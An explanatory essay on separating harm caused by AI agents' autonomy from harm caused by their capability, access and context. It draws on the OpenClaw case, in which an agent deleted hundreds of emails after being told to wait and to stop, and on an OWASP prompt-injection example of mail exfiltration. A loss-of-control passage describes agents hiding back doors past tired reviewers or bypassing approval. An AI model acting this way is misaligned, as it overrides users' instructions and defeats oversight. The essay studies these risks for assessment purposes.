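# Separating harm caused by an AI system's autonomy from harm caused by its capability

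## What autonomy, capability, access and deployment context mean

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that can act as well as produce text, for example by sending messages, editing files, running code or buying things. Companies now let agents handle email, customer records and software, and sometimes the agents do damage. Often the agent did act on its own, but the damage also depends on how skilled it was, which accounts and tools it could reach, and where someone had deployed it. A risk assessor who wants to know what autonomy contributed has to separate these factors, because they call for different remedies. For example, a read-only login can prevent some damage with much less labor than having a person approve every action.

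### The OpenClaw email case

In February 2026 OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant agent that works through chat apps, deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. For weeks she had used it on a small test inbox, where it suggested what to archive or delete. Then she used it on her real inbox and told it "don't action until I tell you to". Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that it bulk-deleted hundreds of messages anyway. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that she ordered it to stop twice, in different words each time. The deletions continued until she ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent and killed its processes.

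Yue diagnosed a memory failure. A language model works from a context window, a limited stretch of text that holds the conversation and everything the agent has read so far. Her real inbox was big enough to fill the window, so OpenClaw compressed the older contents and carried on, as such software does. This step, called "compaction", kept the task but lost the ban on acting.

Krebs on Security (2026) gives the same story, but the accounts rely on Yue's own posts and screenshots. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent reportedly tried to delete her emails. Yue had removed the "be proactive" lines from the agent's instruction files beforehand, but wrote that she might have missed one. Compaction is therefore the best available explanation, though a leftover instruction may have contributed.

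The case got a lot of attention, although only a few emails were lost. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the researcher Kate Crawford raised it on the main stage of Mobile World Congress, where she complained about companies that answer every failure with some version of "the algorithm did it". A better answer starts with what the loss depended on, which could be the system's autonomy, capability, access or deployment context.

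Autonomy is the extent to which an AI system operates without a user's involvement. OpenClaw deleted Yue's emails one after another without anyone confirming the deletions. If the software had required her approval for each deletion, she would have lost only the emails she approved by mistake.

Access is the data, tools, credentials and networks a system can reach. Yue's agent had a connection that let it delete her mail as well as read it. If the connection had been read-only, the agent would still have lost the instruction, but its attempts to delete mail would have failed with errors.

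Capability is what a system can do when it tries, regardless of what its operators permit. Greater capability can make harm more or less likely, and this case shows both effects. A system too weak to operate a mail account could not have deleted hundreds of messages, but a system better at following an instruction through a long session would have kept waiting.

Deployment context is the task, users, stakes and safeguards around a system in use. The same workflow had run on the test inbox for weeks without trouble before Yue moved it to a much larger inbox that she cared about. Deployment context also includes the ways of stopping the agent. Commenters told Yue that OpenClaw has a hard-coded response to a plain "stop" message, so a user who knew that might have halted it from the phone.

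If the autonomy, capability, access or deployment context had been different, most of the email would probably have survived. Saying that autonomy caused the loss is therefore true but not very informative, since it is just as true that the delete permission caused it.

The harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act, so it affects more than one factor. The tools provide access, the memory affects capability, and the loop, with any approval prompts built into it, sets autonomy. If an engineer reports only having "changed the harness" after an incident, readers can't tell which factor changed.

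### Autonomy as a design decision

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that developers can deliberately set a system's autonomy without changing its capabilities or environment. They illustrate this with an imaginary agent, varying only the user's role. The agent runs on a frontier model that can operate a computer, and it has tools for screen navigation, web browsing, code execution and document writing. It shares an ordinary computer with its user, who asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT came out.

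| Level | User's role | What the agent does with the request | Control the user keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Suggests search queries, summarises reports on request, completes code | Plans and drives the whole job |
| L2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan, then takes a share of the work, such as reading the reports | Edits the plan and can take over the agent's work at any time |
| L3 | Consultant | Plans and does the work, and asks for direction along the way | Can pause it, comment and request changes, but cannot take over |
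| L4 | Approver | Works alone until it meets a login screen, a missing key or a consequential action | Approves, refuses, supplies credentials |
| L5 | Observer | Produces the full report, with analysis and figures | Reads the logs and has an emergency off-switch |

These sketches were not tested by experiment, but they are enough to support the narrow claim that anyone who can add a confirmation box to a program can lower its autonomy without changing the model. The claim that autonomy is independent of capability and environment is less well supported, and Feng and colleagues concede that both influence autonomy. They also propose "autonomy certificates", in which a third party states the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. A new tool or environment can invalidate the certificate.

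Their proposed way of measuring autonomy has a bigger problem. The evaluator first runs the agent without help, then adds user involvement until the agent reaches some threshold of success, and sets the autonomy level by how much involvement it needed. An agent built to run unattended might fail half its tasks. Because it needs help to pass, it would get a low autonomy level even though it runs unattended in practice, which is the opposite of what a risk assessor needs. The procedure measures how much independence an agent can handle, which is closer to capability. The survey *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) also treats autonomy as something close to capability, defining it as an agent's "capacity" to operate without external guidance.

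Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request, whether human or AI. An agent that checks every step with another agent therefore has low autonomy on their scale, even if no person is involved. When the concern is harm that a person could have stopped, the assessor should treat the two agents as one system, which is highly autonomous.

They also separate autonomy from agency, which many writers use as a synonym. They define agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, and giving a system few tools limits it. Autonomy concerns whether the user takes part. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) builds on this by treating the two as independent axes with five levels each. Agency still combines skill and access, since an agent may fail to carry out an action because it lacks the skill or because it lacks the password. The glossary of *Risks and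 Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) has separate entries for agency and for "action space", meaning the tools, permissions and systems within an agent's reach. This finer distinction is more useful for working out the cause of a harm, because revoking a password and swapping in a weaker model are very different interventions.

### What a system can do and what it may do

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) make a similar separation in *Separating Capability from Permission*, writing from inside ExxonMobil, which has to decide which agents to approve. They say Feng's levels describe the human's role clearly but offer no procedure for assessing what an agent can do or what might follow from a given assignment, so they propose a pair of scales.

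Allowed Autonomy Levels run from A1 to A5. At A1 a person calls the agent for one bounded task. At A2 the agent advises and people carry out the advice. At A3 it acts under supervision, and each action needs approval, a way to reverse it or some other mitigation. At A4 people set the goal and limits but do not approve individual steps. At A5 the agent runs by itself within policies the organisation wrote beforehand. Autonomous Capability Levels run from C1, a model that returns a result when called, to C5, a system that can run an entire operation.

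A system's capability level limits how autonomously it can run. The highest feasible autonomy level is A1 for a C1 system, and so on up to A5 for C5, and the organisation picks a level at or below that limit according to the risk. Zheng and colleagues describe two deployed systems, both run one level below their limit. The first finds and repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data. It is rated C4 because it can chain detection, diagnosis and repair towards a general goal, but the company runs it at A3 because an unsupervised repair job can corrupt other data downstream. The second answers engineers' questions about oil wells, drawing on roughly 20,000 field reports a year. It is rated C3 but runs at A2, only as an adviser, because nobody can undo the mistake of putting wrongly sized equipment down a well.

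The data system is a clear example of how one system can run at two levels of autonomy. According to the paper, it could also run at A2 with no need to reassess its capability.

A single agent can have different levels of autonomy for different tasks. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's infocomm and media regulator, IMDA, includes a case study of an IT help-desk agent at the software company Dayos. The agent resolves about 60% of tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it diagnoses the fault and an engineer must approve the fix. It does not handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes.

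### Granted and exercised autonomy

All of these levels describe somebody's decision about how much autonomy a system should have. Granted autonomy is the independence an operator permits, and exercised autonomy is the independence with which the system acts. In the email case, the two were completely different. Yue permitted the system to make suggestions and to delete emails only when she said so, which is about A3 on the ExxonMobil scale. The system's behavior looked like L5 on Feng's scale, because she could watch but the only control that worked was shutting it down.

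*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) draws a related distinction between how much autonomy a system receives and how reliably it uses that autonomy. Reliability concerns whether the system acts well, which is different from whether it exercises autonomy by acting alone. For example, an agent could exercise autonomy by ignoring an order to wait, yet still act well by deleting only junk.

The difference matters when counting incidents. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether supervised agents do less harm. If she codes Yue's case as supervised, based on what was on paper, it counts as evidence that supervision fails. If she codes it as unsupervised, based on behaviour, it counts as evidence that lack of supervision is dangerous. Either coding is defensible if she says which one she used, but a dataset that mixes them is nearly useless.

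The gap existed because Yue's rule was only in the chat. IMDA advises operators of OpenClaw to enforce human approval with system-level controls where they can, because guardrails in the prompt may be bypassed or "forgotten". If the mail software requires confirmation, an unconfirmed deletion will not go through, even if compaction erases every instruction in the context window. After the incident, the agent wrote Yue's rule into a memory file that survives compaction. That is an improvement, but the rule still depends on the model following it.

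An agent can also act less independently than its permissions allow, by stopping to ask when it could proceed alone. An assessor who looks only at permissions will then overstate how much the agent did independently.

### Two test cases

The definitions ought to give sensible results on extreme cases, and Feng and colleagues supply a good pair.

An agent that can call only a calculator and runs all day in the background with nobody watching has almost no access, low capability and high autonomy. The autonomy rating depends on the definition. IMDA's would give a mixed result, because it considers both how much discretion the instructions leave and how much humans take part, and this agent has no discretion and no supervision. The definition used above counts only the user's involvement, which is better for studying harm because what matters is whether anyone is there to catch a mistake. Whether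 the mistake matters depends on the deployment context, since a wrong sum is harmless in a hobby spreadsheet but not in a drug dose.

The calculator also conflicts with the ceiling. Something this limited belongs near C1, where Zheng and colleagues allow at most A1, yet here it runs unattended without problems. They say elsewhere that a less capable system may have more freedom within a tightly constrained scope, so the ceiling only makes sense relative to a task. A calculator can do arithmetic on its own but can't manage a supply chain. The ceiling also only marks how much autonomy is workable, and a careless operator can still grant a system more than it can handle.

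A powerful agent that has many tools but asks before every step has high capability and access but low autonomy. It can still do plenty of harm, because an action has the same effects whether or not someone approved it. Feng and colleagues make this point against safety frameworks that use autonomous completion of a task as a threshold for risk. An L4 agent that needs only one click from its user to earn money poses similar risks to an L5 agent that earns it by itself, even though the L5 agent looks more dangerous. Low autonomy protects people to the extent that the person approving the steps catches the bad ones, and reviewers make mistakes. The protection also depends on what makes the agent ask. If it asks only because a line in its prompt tells it to, it may stop asking during a long session, as happened with Yue's inbox.

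So the agent with more autonomy is the safer of the two in most settings. How much risk autonomy adds depends on what the system can do and what it can access. An assessor therefore can't look up that risk in a table of autonomy levels.

### How existing risk schemes divide the sources

OWASP, an open-source security community, comes closest to providing a ready-made division. Its *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* traces damaging actions by systems built on language models to excessive functionality, excessive permissions or excessive autonomy. In its example, an assistant app is meant to summarise incoming mail, but the plugin its developer chose can also send messages. An attacker sends an email whose hidden instructions lead the assistant to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it. The developer could remove the excess functionality by using a plugin that only reads mail,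 or remove the excess permission by logging in with read-only rights. The user could remove the excess autonomy by reviewing each draft and pressing "send" by hand.

Functionality and permissions are both forms of access, as defined above. OWASP leaves out capability because it defines the vulnerability regardless of what made the model malfunction. That's reasonable for a list of fixes, but an analysis of causes has to allow for capability, because a model that recognised the trick would also have prevented the theft.

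Unlike the summarising app in the example, which never needed to send anything, Yue's agent was meant to delete mail once she had said yes, so the delete permission was not excessive for the job. Of the three remedies, only the approval step would have left her with the assistant she wanted. That makes her case a better candidate than most for the label "harm from autonomy", even though a read-only connection would also have prevented the harm.

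SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that excessive agency has since moved from sixth place to third in the 2026 edition of the list, which still describes it as too much functionality, permission or autonomy. For this edition, OWASP (2026) checked its experts' judgement against thousands of real incidents. The higher rank is decent evidence that the three causes together are a growing problem, but it doesn't show how much autonomy contributes because they share one entry.

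Singapore's IMDA uses two schemes. The first separates an agent's action-space from its autonomy. IMDA's example is a software engineering agent. One version may search and read any file to diagnose a fault, but cannot write to files or reach outside systems. Another may browse the web and modify files, but only with human approval at each step or according to a fixed procedure. The second scheme, for risk, lists autonomy among the factors that make an error more likely, and access to sensitive data, the scope of actions and their reversibility among those that affect its severity. This division is too neat, because IMDA also warns in the same document that agents act too fast for overseers to catch unauthorised actions in time, and that mistakes compound over later steps. Yue's first lost email was an error, but the next few hundred were lost because Yue could not interrupt the agent, so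 autonomy also increased the severity.

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) presents the other scheme, the Agentic Risk and Capability framework. It traces risk to an agent's components (the model, tools, instructions and memory), to the design of the system around it, and to its capabilities, defined as the actions a system can autonomously execute with the tools and resources it has access to. This definition combines autonomy, access and skill. The organisation considers context later, when it scores each risk for impact and likelihood. In one example, a coding agent that might delete database tables gets 3 out of 5 for impact because it only deploys to a test environment.

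Khoo and colleagues' framework works well as the checklist for developers they meant it to be, but it cannot isolate autonomy. A coding agent loses the "capability" of deleting tables autonomously if its database tool is removed or if a person must confirm each deletion, so the framework records these two quite different changes as the same one.

The question for attribution is how much harm would remain if someone lowered the system's autonomy and changed nothing else, which is narrower than the questions these schemes were built to answer. The test lowers autonomy rather than raising it because an operator can make a capable agent ask for permission, whereas giving an agent more independence than it can handle mostly shows how badly it copes. In Yue's case, the test would keep the same model, overfull inbox, compaction and power to delete, and add one confirmation step enforced by the software.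 Some email would probably still be wrongly deleted, since anyone who skims a list of several hundred proposed deletions will approve a few bad ones. The result would hold only for that baseline, and comparing the agent with a human assistant, or with Yue sorting her own mail, would give a different number.

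## Choosing the comparison in marginal-risk and uplift studies

Any figure for the harm that autonomy adds is a marginal risk, meaning the difference in risk between a system and a stated baseline. The choice of baseline can affect that figure more than anything the system does. Suppose a company sells an agent that clears out customers' mailboxes, and it deletes something the customer needed in 90 of every 1,000 mailboxes. The table compares this agent with five baselines, using invented figures.

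| Baseline | Mailboxes damaged per 1,000 | Marginal risk of the agent | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody clears the mailbox | 0 | +90 | Everything the agent brings |
| A person clears it by hand | 20 | +70 | Skill, speed, tools, and who acts |
| The same product with last year's model | 120 | −30 | Capability |
| A competitor's agent | 100 | −10 | Model, harness, tools and safeguards |
| The same agent, with a person approving each deletion | 30 | +60 | Autonomy |

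The company could advertise the agent as safer than last year's version, and a critic could reply that it damages more than four times as many mailboxes as a person would. Both claims would be true, but neither shows how much of the damage comes from the agent's autonomy.

### Marginal risk and the baselines in use

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to open foundation models, general-purpose AI models whose trained weights anyone can download. Policymakers feared that criminals would use them for scams, cyberattacks and bioweapons. The paper argued that the relevant quantity is the risk that open models add beyond that of closed models or older technology such as web search. A language model that explains the biology of a dangerous pathogen adds little risk if the same facts are on Wikipedia.

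Kapoor and colleagues' framework has six steps. Before looking for evidence that open models increase the risk, the assessor names the threat and the people likely to carry it out, describes the risk that exists without open models, and describes the defences already in place. The last two steps are to consider how easily defenders could adapt and to state the assumptions and uncertainties. When Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published misuse studies against these steps, they found the analysis incomplete in six. They say this leaves the studies insufficient to show that open models increase the risk, but doesn't make them wrong.

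"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" assesses the marginal risk of open models in two cases. It rates the risk as low for finding software flaws, because attackers had automated tools for this long before language models, and defenders can use the same tools. It rates the risk as considerable for fake sexual images. Photoshop already existed, but open models let people with no editing skill produce images of a specific person, and victims had already been harmed. The finding about software flaws dates from February 2024, when the researchers knew of no attacker who had succeeded with an open model, and models have improved too much since then for it to be relied on now.

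The framework allows hypothetical baselines as well as the status quo. For instance, an assessor could compare open release with release through a company's own servers, but would then have to check whether the company's safeguards work, since users get around those too.

A no-AI baseline can show whether a technology makes the world more dangerous, which is what Kapoor and colleagues asked, but it isn't suited to working out what caused the harm. The difference between a world with an agent and a world without one combines the effects of the model's skill, its tools, its independence and the number of people who adopt it.

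Comparing a model with its predecessor removes most of the effects of what the two share, which can include autonomy. If last year's agent and this year's agent both delete mail without asking, the difference in harm between them includes almost none of the harm caused by not asking, even if an approval step would have saved most of the mail. If the new version also runs longer between check-ins, the comparison mixes the effects of greater autonomy with those of greater capability.

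A human baseline has different weaknesses. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe. It notes that developers often argue an AI system is "no worse than baseline" when nobody has formally certified the human or automated process used as the baseline. The person clearing a mailbox also differs from the agent in more than independence. She works slowly, knows which clients matter and can phone a colleague.

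Competitors' models are the most controversial baseline. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 referred to this baseline, explicitly or implicitly. OpenAI's framework, for example, allowed it to relax its safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI could do so only if it judged that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announced the change, and stayed more protective than the other developer. Williams and colleagues remark that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

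A competitor's product is close to useless as a baseline for attributing harm to autonomy or capability. The two products may differ in model, harness, tools and users, and a company usually can't see most of those differences from outside.

A supervised version of the same agent holds all of these fixed, as in the test proposed for Yue's inbox. It is the only one of the five baselines in the table that isolates autonomy.

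### Whether marginal risk excuses dangerous systems

Baselines also change over time. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, contrast a pre-AI baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a post-AI baseline that includes the most risk-enabling models already available. They found developers' safety policies inconsistent about which baseline applies. They worry that under a post-AI baseline, each new model can appear to add little risk while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

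Suppose developers release a model whenever it adds no more than 10% to existing fraud losses. If seven successive releases each add the full 10%, losses reach 1.1⁷, or about 1.95 times their original level, even though every release passed the test. If each model had been measured against the pre-AI baseline instead, the cumulative increase would have been visible, and somebody would probably have objected before the seventh release.

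Autonomy can increase gradually in the same way. A vendor might let its agent run ten minutes longer between check-ins with each release and find almost no extra harm each time, because it compares the agent only with the previous release. Comparing every release with the same supervised baseline would reveal the accumulated harm. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers say which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and be ready to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

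A harsher objection is that companies can use marginal risk to excuse almost any product by pointing to something just as bad. Williams and colleagues consider marginal risk sensible in general but make roughly this complaint about competitor baselines. Under such baselines, the least careful developer sets the standard, and if one company drops its safeguards, the others have a reason to follow.

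Williams and colleagues also show that "someone else already offers this" is often a bad argument even on its own terms. The argument is strongest when the concern is a terrorist who needs only one helpful model, but even then the terrorist has to know about the more dangerous model and be able to switch to it. It fails for bad health advice, where the harm grows with the number of people who receive it. For loss of control, they expect risks to compound. If one risky model carries a 1% chance of a disaster, a second could double that chance, and the two models might also interact. They compare this to a worker who spends a career in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer, so each mine's owner could correctly say that precautions at that mine alone would not have saved him.

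The objection is convincing against competitor baselines but weaker against a supervised baseline, which doesn't get worse when a rival behaves badly. But a company could still cheat by comparing its agent with a badly supervised version. If the reviewer approves everything without reading it, the two versions do equal harm, and the company can report that autonomy adds no harm.

The usual reply is to report absolute risk beside marginal risk. Ninety damaged mailboxes per 1,000 may be too many for the company to sell the product, whatever the baseline, but the marginal figure of 60 is still useful because it shows that an approval step would help. Kapoor and colleagues don't present their framework as a complete basis for release decisions, and they note that it doesn't weigh risks against benefits. Reporting both figures works well for damaged mailboxes, which are easy to count, but less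 well for catastrophes, which are so rare and so dependent on circumstances that, as Williams and colleagues point out, their absolute probability is much harder to estimate than a difference in probability.

### SaferAI's quantitative risk models

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has tried to estimate both. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) define risk through a chain of events that ends in harm. For an attack by people, they multiply four quantities: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attempt.

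The analyst first estimates these quantities for a world where AI gives attackers no help, using historical rates, case studies and expert review. Experts then look at tasks from a benchmark, a standard test of AI ability, and estimate what each quantity would become if a given task were the hardest one the attackers' AI could solve. They give a best guess and a range, discuss their answers and estimate again. A computer simulation then draws values from the ranges many times to produce a distribution of total harm.

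Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 criminal groups each make 4 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The baseline harm is 100 × 4 × 0.05 × $1 million = $20 million a year. If AI raises the first three figures to 120 groups, 5 attempts and 6%, the total becomes $36 million. The marginal risk is therefore $16 million a year, and the new total is 1.8 times the baseline. The main advantage of this method is that anyone who thinks the result is too high can say which of the four estimates they dispute.

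To check their expert review of the baselines, Murray and colleagues secretly altered three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one cybersecurity reviewer, along with the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the check involved only one reviewer on one occasion.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. In their "no AI" baseline, attackers may have AI, but it is too weak to solve even the easiest benchmark task considered. Most of the baseline's statistics come from the few years before criminals adopted AI widely.

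With the AI of late 2025, estimated harm was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. It was lower in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies. The report attributes these decreases partly to the estimators, most of which were language models playing security experts. They predicted that AI tools would cause attackers some friction, and they gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline had, which lowered the average. In the one scenario that human experts also assessed, their estimates of the increase were much larger, in places by more than a factor of ten.

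The report gives total expected losses as well as ratios to the baseline, as the reply to the objection requires. But Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and they are right, given such large disagreements.

The method wasn't designed to separate autonomy from capability. The input that varies is a benchmark score, which measures what the AI can solve. One gang might ask a chatbot for code and paste it in by hand, while another leaves an agent running inside a victim's network overnight. If both gangs use the same model, the score is the same, and the expert has to imagine some mixture of the two uses.

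### A supervised baseline for loss of control

SaferAI intends the method to cover loss of control too, where an AI system acts in ways that people can no longer stop or correct. Murray and colleagues acknowledge in passing that in these scenarios "there is no 'baseline'". For phishing, analysts can start from a historical rate, because criminals sent phishing emails before AI. But nobody can lose control of an AI that doesn't exist, so the no-AI risk is zero by definition and the marginal risk equals the total risk, which analysts can't estimate from the historical record.

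Comparing the system with a supervised version of itself could fill part of this gap. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, each of which attempts 2 destructive actions a year. Without supervision, 90% of the attempts take effect and each of those costs $10,000, so the annual harm is $18 million. If reviewers cut that share to 30%, the harm falls to $6 million, and autonomy accounts for the other $12 million. These numbers are invented too, but a company could collect real ones by running both versions, without data from a world without AI.

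The example assumes that supervision changes only the share of attempts that take effect. In practice, an agent that waits for approval also gets less done. If it completes half as many tasks and so attempts 1 destructive action a year instead of 2, the harm falls to $3 million and the gap widens to $15 million. The extra $3 million reduction comes from slower work, and the company could have achieved about the same by running fewer agents. An assessor should report harm per task as well as per year, so that slower work isn't mistaken for better supervision.

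A more serious problem is that the supervised version can also get out of control. An agent might hide a back door in a long code change that a tired reviewer approves. Since that harm occurs in both versions, subtracting one from the other cancels it out and understates the danger. Or the agent might bypass the approval step altogether, and the assessor would then be comparing two systems that are both unsupervised in practice.

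The supervised version is a usable baseline for accidents and for reckless actions that a reviewer would recognise, such as a command to erase a database. It is a poor baseline for scenarios in which an agent deceives its overseers, which are the ones that worry many researchers most. In those scenarios, the assessor should report the absolute risk of each version and not rely on the difference between them.

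### What an uplift trial estimates

Expert guesses are a weak basis for any of these comparisons, and an uplift trial replaces them with an experiment. Uplift is how much having an AI system changes what people can accomplish. The term causes some confusion. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations for such experiments, points out that the UK AI Safety Institute used it for help to bad actors, while OpenAI used it for the improvement from one model version to the next. The term also implies a gain, although AI can make people worse at a task.

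In a typical trial, researchers recruit people, measure their skills, and randomly assign them to work with or without AI. Everyone gets the same task and time limit, and graders score the results without knowing who had AI. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may be more skilled or motivated than people who don't.

Suppose 50 of 100 people offered AI complete the task, compared with 30 of 100 without it. The offer of AI then raises the completion rate by an estimated 20 percentage points. If only 80 of the 100 people offered AI used it, and the offer had no effect on the other 20, the estimated effect on users is 20 ÷ 0.8, or 25 percentage points. Under the guidelines, researchers should report the effect of the offer as the main result, because the people who chose to use AI are not a random group.

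The guidelines also say that conditions should be identical except for AI access. The control group should see the same interface with the AI features switched off, and researchers should fix the model version and check that nobody in the control group is secretly using a chatbot. But even a trial that does all this doesn't isolate the effect of autonomy, because AI access can introduce a capable model, new tools and a system that acts by itself, all at once. The guidelines note that older reporting standards don't explain how to record the AI's degree of autonomy, so readers of a published trial may not be able to tell which of these it introduced.

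Uplift trials usually measure whether a task was completed, not how much harm was done. That is enough when completing the task is itself dangerous, as with making a weapon. If an agent might delete someone's email, researchers have to count the damage separately.

CORE-Bench is a benchmark in which agents rerun the code behind published papers to see whether they get the same results. By 2026 the best agents scored close to 100%, so Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, tested whether an agent also helps a person do the same kind of work. Their small randomized experiment, on 20 machine-learning and social-science papers, compared people working alone with people working alongside an agent.

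The agent cut completion time by more than half, a statistically significant result. The true effect is probably larger, because one-fifth of the sessions without an agent hit the three-hour limit before the person finished, whereas every session with an agent ended in time. The trial could record only three hours for someone who would have needed five, which makes working alone look faster than it is.

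This is good evidence that agents speed up the work. It doesn't estimate the effect of the agent's autonomy, since the people without an agent also lacked its model and tools. The high benchmark scores can't provide that estimate either, because agents got them by answering set questions on 39 prepared tasks, not by replacing the people in the trial under the same conditions.

### The Los Alamos laboratory study

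*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI could teach laboratory skill. This kind of uplift is more worrying than help with written plans, because plans for making a biological weapon are of little use to someone who lacks basic laboratory skills. The researchers recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no experience of this kind of work. Five had only internet access, and the other five also had ChatGPT o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI.

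The task was a harmless stand-in. Over three days, participants had to put a ring of DNA into *E. coli* bacteria, grow the bacteria and get them to produce proinsulin, the precursor of insulin. Each person could try twice. The researchers then used a mass spectrometer to check for the protein.

| Outcome | Internet only | ChatGPT and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
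| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Protein confirmed | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The results favor ChatGPT, but they are weak evidence. Only four people finished on the first attempt. If ChatGPT made no difference, random assignment would still put at least three of those four in the ChatGPT group about 26% of the time. After two attempts, the groups differed by one person. Experts also helped participants in both groups who got stuck, which probably let some of the internet group finish who would otherwise have failed.

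Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge that their study was too small for statistical significance. They argue that uplift studies shouldn't aim for it, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation and success in a laboratory is too hard to measure. They would rather record which mistakes people make at each step and how the AI changes those mistakes. In an early version that used video and voice, for example, ChatGPT kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had no red button. That observation led them to suggest, as a safeguard, that models refuse to explain how to operate common laboratory equipment.

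The 2026 guidelines recommend nearly the opposite. Researchers should state their hypotheses before collecting data, report effect sizes with confidence intervals, and, for new causal claims, look for a p-value below 0.005 rather than the usual 0.05. With five people in each group, no result could meet that threshold, because even if everyone with ChatGPT had succeeded and everyone without it had failed, the two-sided p-value would have been about 0.008.

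The two sides are closer than this suggests. The guidelines also call for interviews, screen recordings and chat logs to explain why an effect occurs. Romero-Severson and colleagues want at least one large experiment, perhaps run by several institutions together, that researchers could use to develop cheaper tests. Their rule of thumb bases its size on how likely the imagined attacker is to give up after a failure. If that chance is only 1%, the AI group should have about 100 people. The guidelines are untested as a package, as the paper acknowledges.

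The guidelines' approach is better for attributing harm to autonomy. Variation between people is a reason to randomize more of them, because a difference of one or two people can't give a reliable estimate, however closely researchers observe them. But a trial of supervised agents also needs the descriptive work. If the logs show reviewers approving a deletion every half-second, the supervised arm wasn't supervised, and the assessor needs to know that before interpreting the difference between the arms.

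### A trial with four arms

The CORE-Bench trial compared a person alone with a person assisted by an agent, and the Los Alamos study compared a person alone with a person using a chatbot. To find out what autonomy contributes, a trial also needs an agent that works alone and the same agent under supervision. For the mailbox company, the four arms would be these:

- A person clears the mailbox alone.
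- A person clears it with advice from a chatbot, which runs on the agent's model but can't open or change the mailbox.
- The agent does the work, and a person approves each deletion.
- The agent does the work alone.

Researchers would randomly assign mailboxes to the four arms. Suppose the damage rates in those arms are, in order, 20, 24, 30 and 90 mailboxes per 1,000. There are six pairwise differences between these rates.

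| Comparison | Difference per 1,000 | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot user against person alone | +4 | Adds the model's advice |
| Approved agent against chatbot user | +6 | Gives the AI tools, permissions and a loop, and turns the person from a worker into a checker |
| Agent alone against approved agent | +60 | Removes the approval |
| Approved agent against person alone | +10 | Adds the model, tools and permissions, and changes the person's job |
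| Agent alone against chatbot user | +66 | Adds tools and permissions, and removes the person |
| Agent alone against person alone | +70 | Replaces the person entirely |

Comparing the chatbot user with the person alone is an ordinary uplift trial with damage as the outcome, and it measures the effect of the model's advice while a human still does everything. Comparing the agent alone with the person alone is what a manager considering automation would want, and it is also the comparison most likely to make headlines. The agent alone damages 70 more mailboxes than the person alone, and 10 of those extra cases appear even when someone approves every deletion.

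Four of the six comparisons compare an agent with either the chatbot user or the unaided person. All four change access, because the agent can delete mail directly and a chatbot can't. They also change the harness, which can matter as much as the model. Nadgir and colleagues found that one model, GPT-5.4, scored 95% on CORE-Bench in one harness and 51% in another. To separate these effects, a company could add an arm in which the agent reads the mailbox and lists what to delete, and a person then deletes those messages by hand. That agent would have the same model and reading tools but could not delete mail.

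Only the comparison between the agent alone and the approved agent leaves access and tools unchanged, and keeping them unchanged takes work. In Feng and colleagues' scheme, an agent at the approver level stops when it needs a password, and its user types it in. If researchers remove the user, they have to store the password where the agent can use it, which gives the agent more access than before. They can solve this by storing the same credentials for both versions.

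Reviewers can also give the agent information as well as veto its actions. If a reviewer rejects a deletion and explains that the sender is the company's landlord, the agent may make better decisions for the rest of the session. Part of the difference then reflects better information. Researchers can limit reviewers to "approve" and "reject", which better isolates the effect of the veto. They can also allow comments, which is closer to how people work with agents, and say that they are measuring supervision in this fuller sense.

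The software should enforce the approval step, since an instruction in the chat can disappear, as Summer Yue discovered. The trial should run on copies of mailboxes so that nobody loses real mail, but reviewers who know that nothing is at stake may skim.

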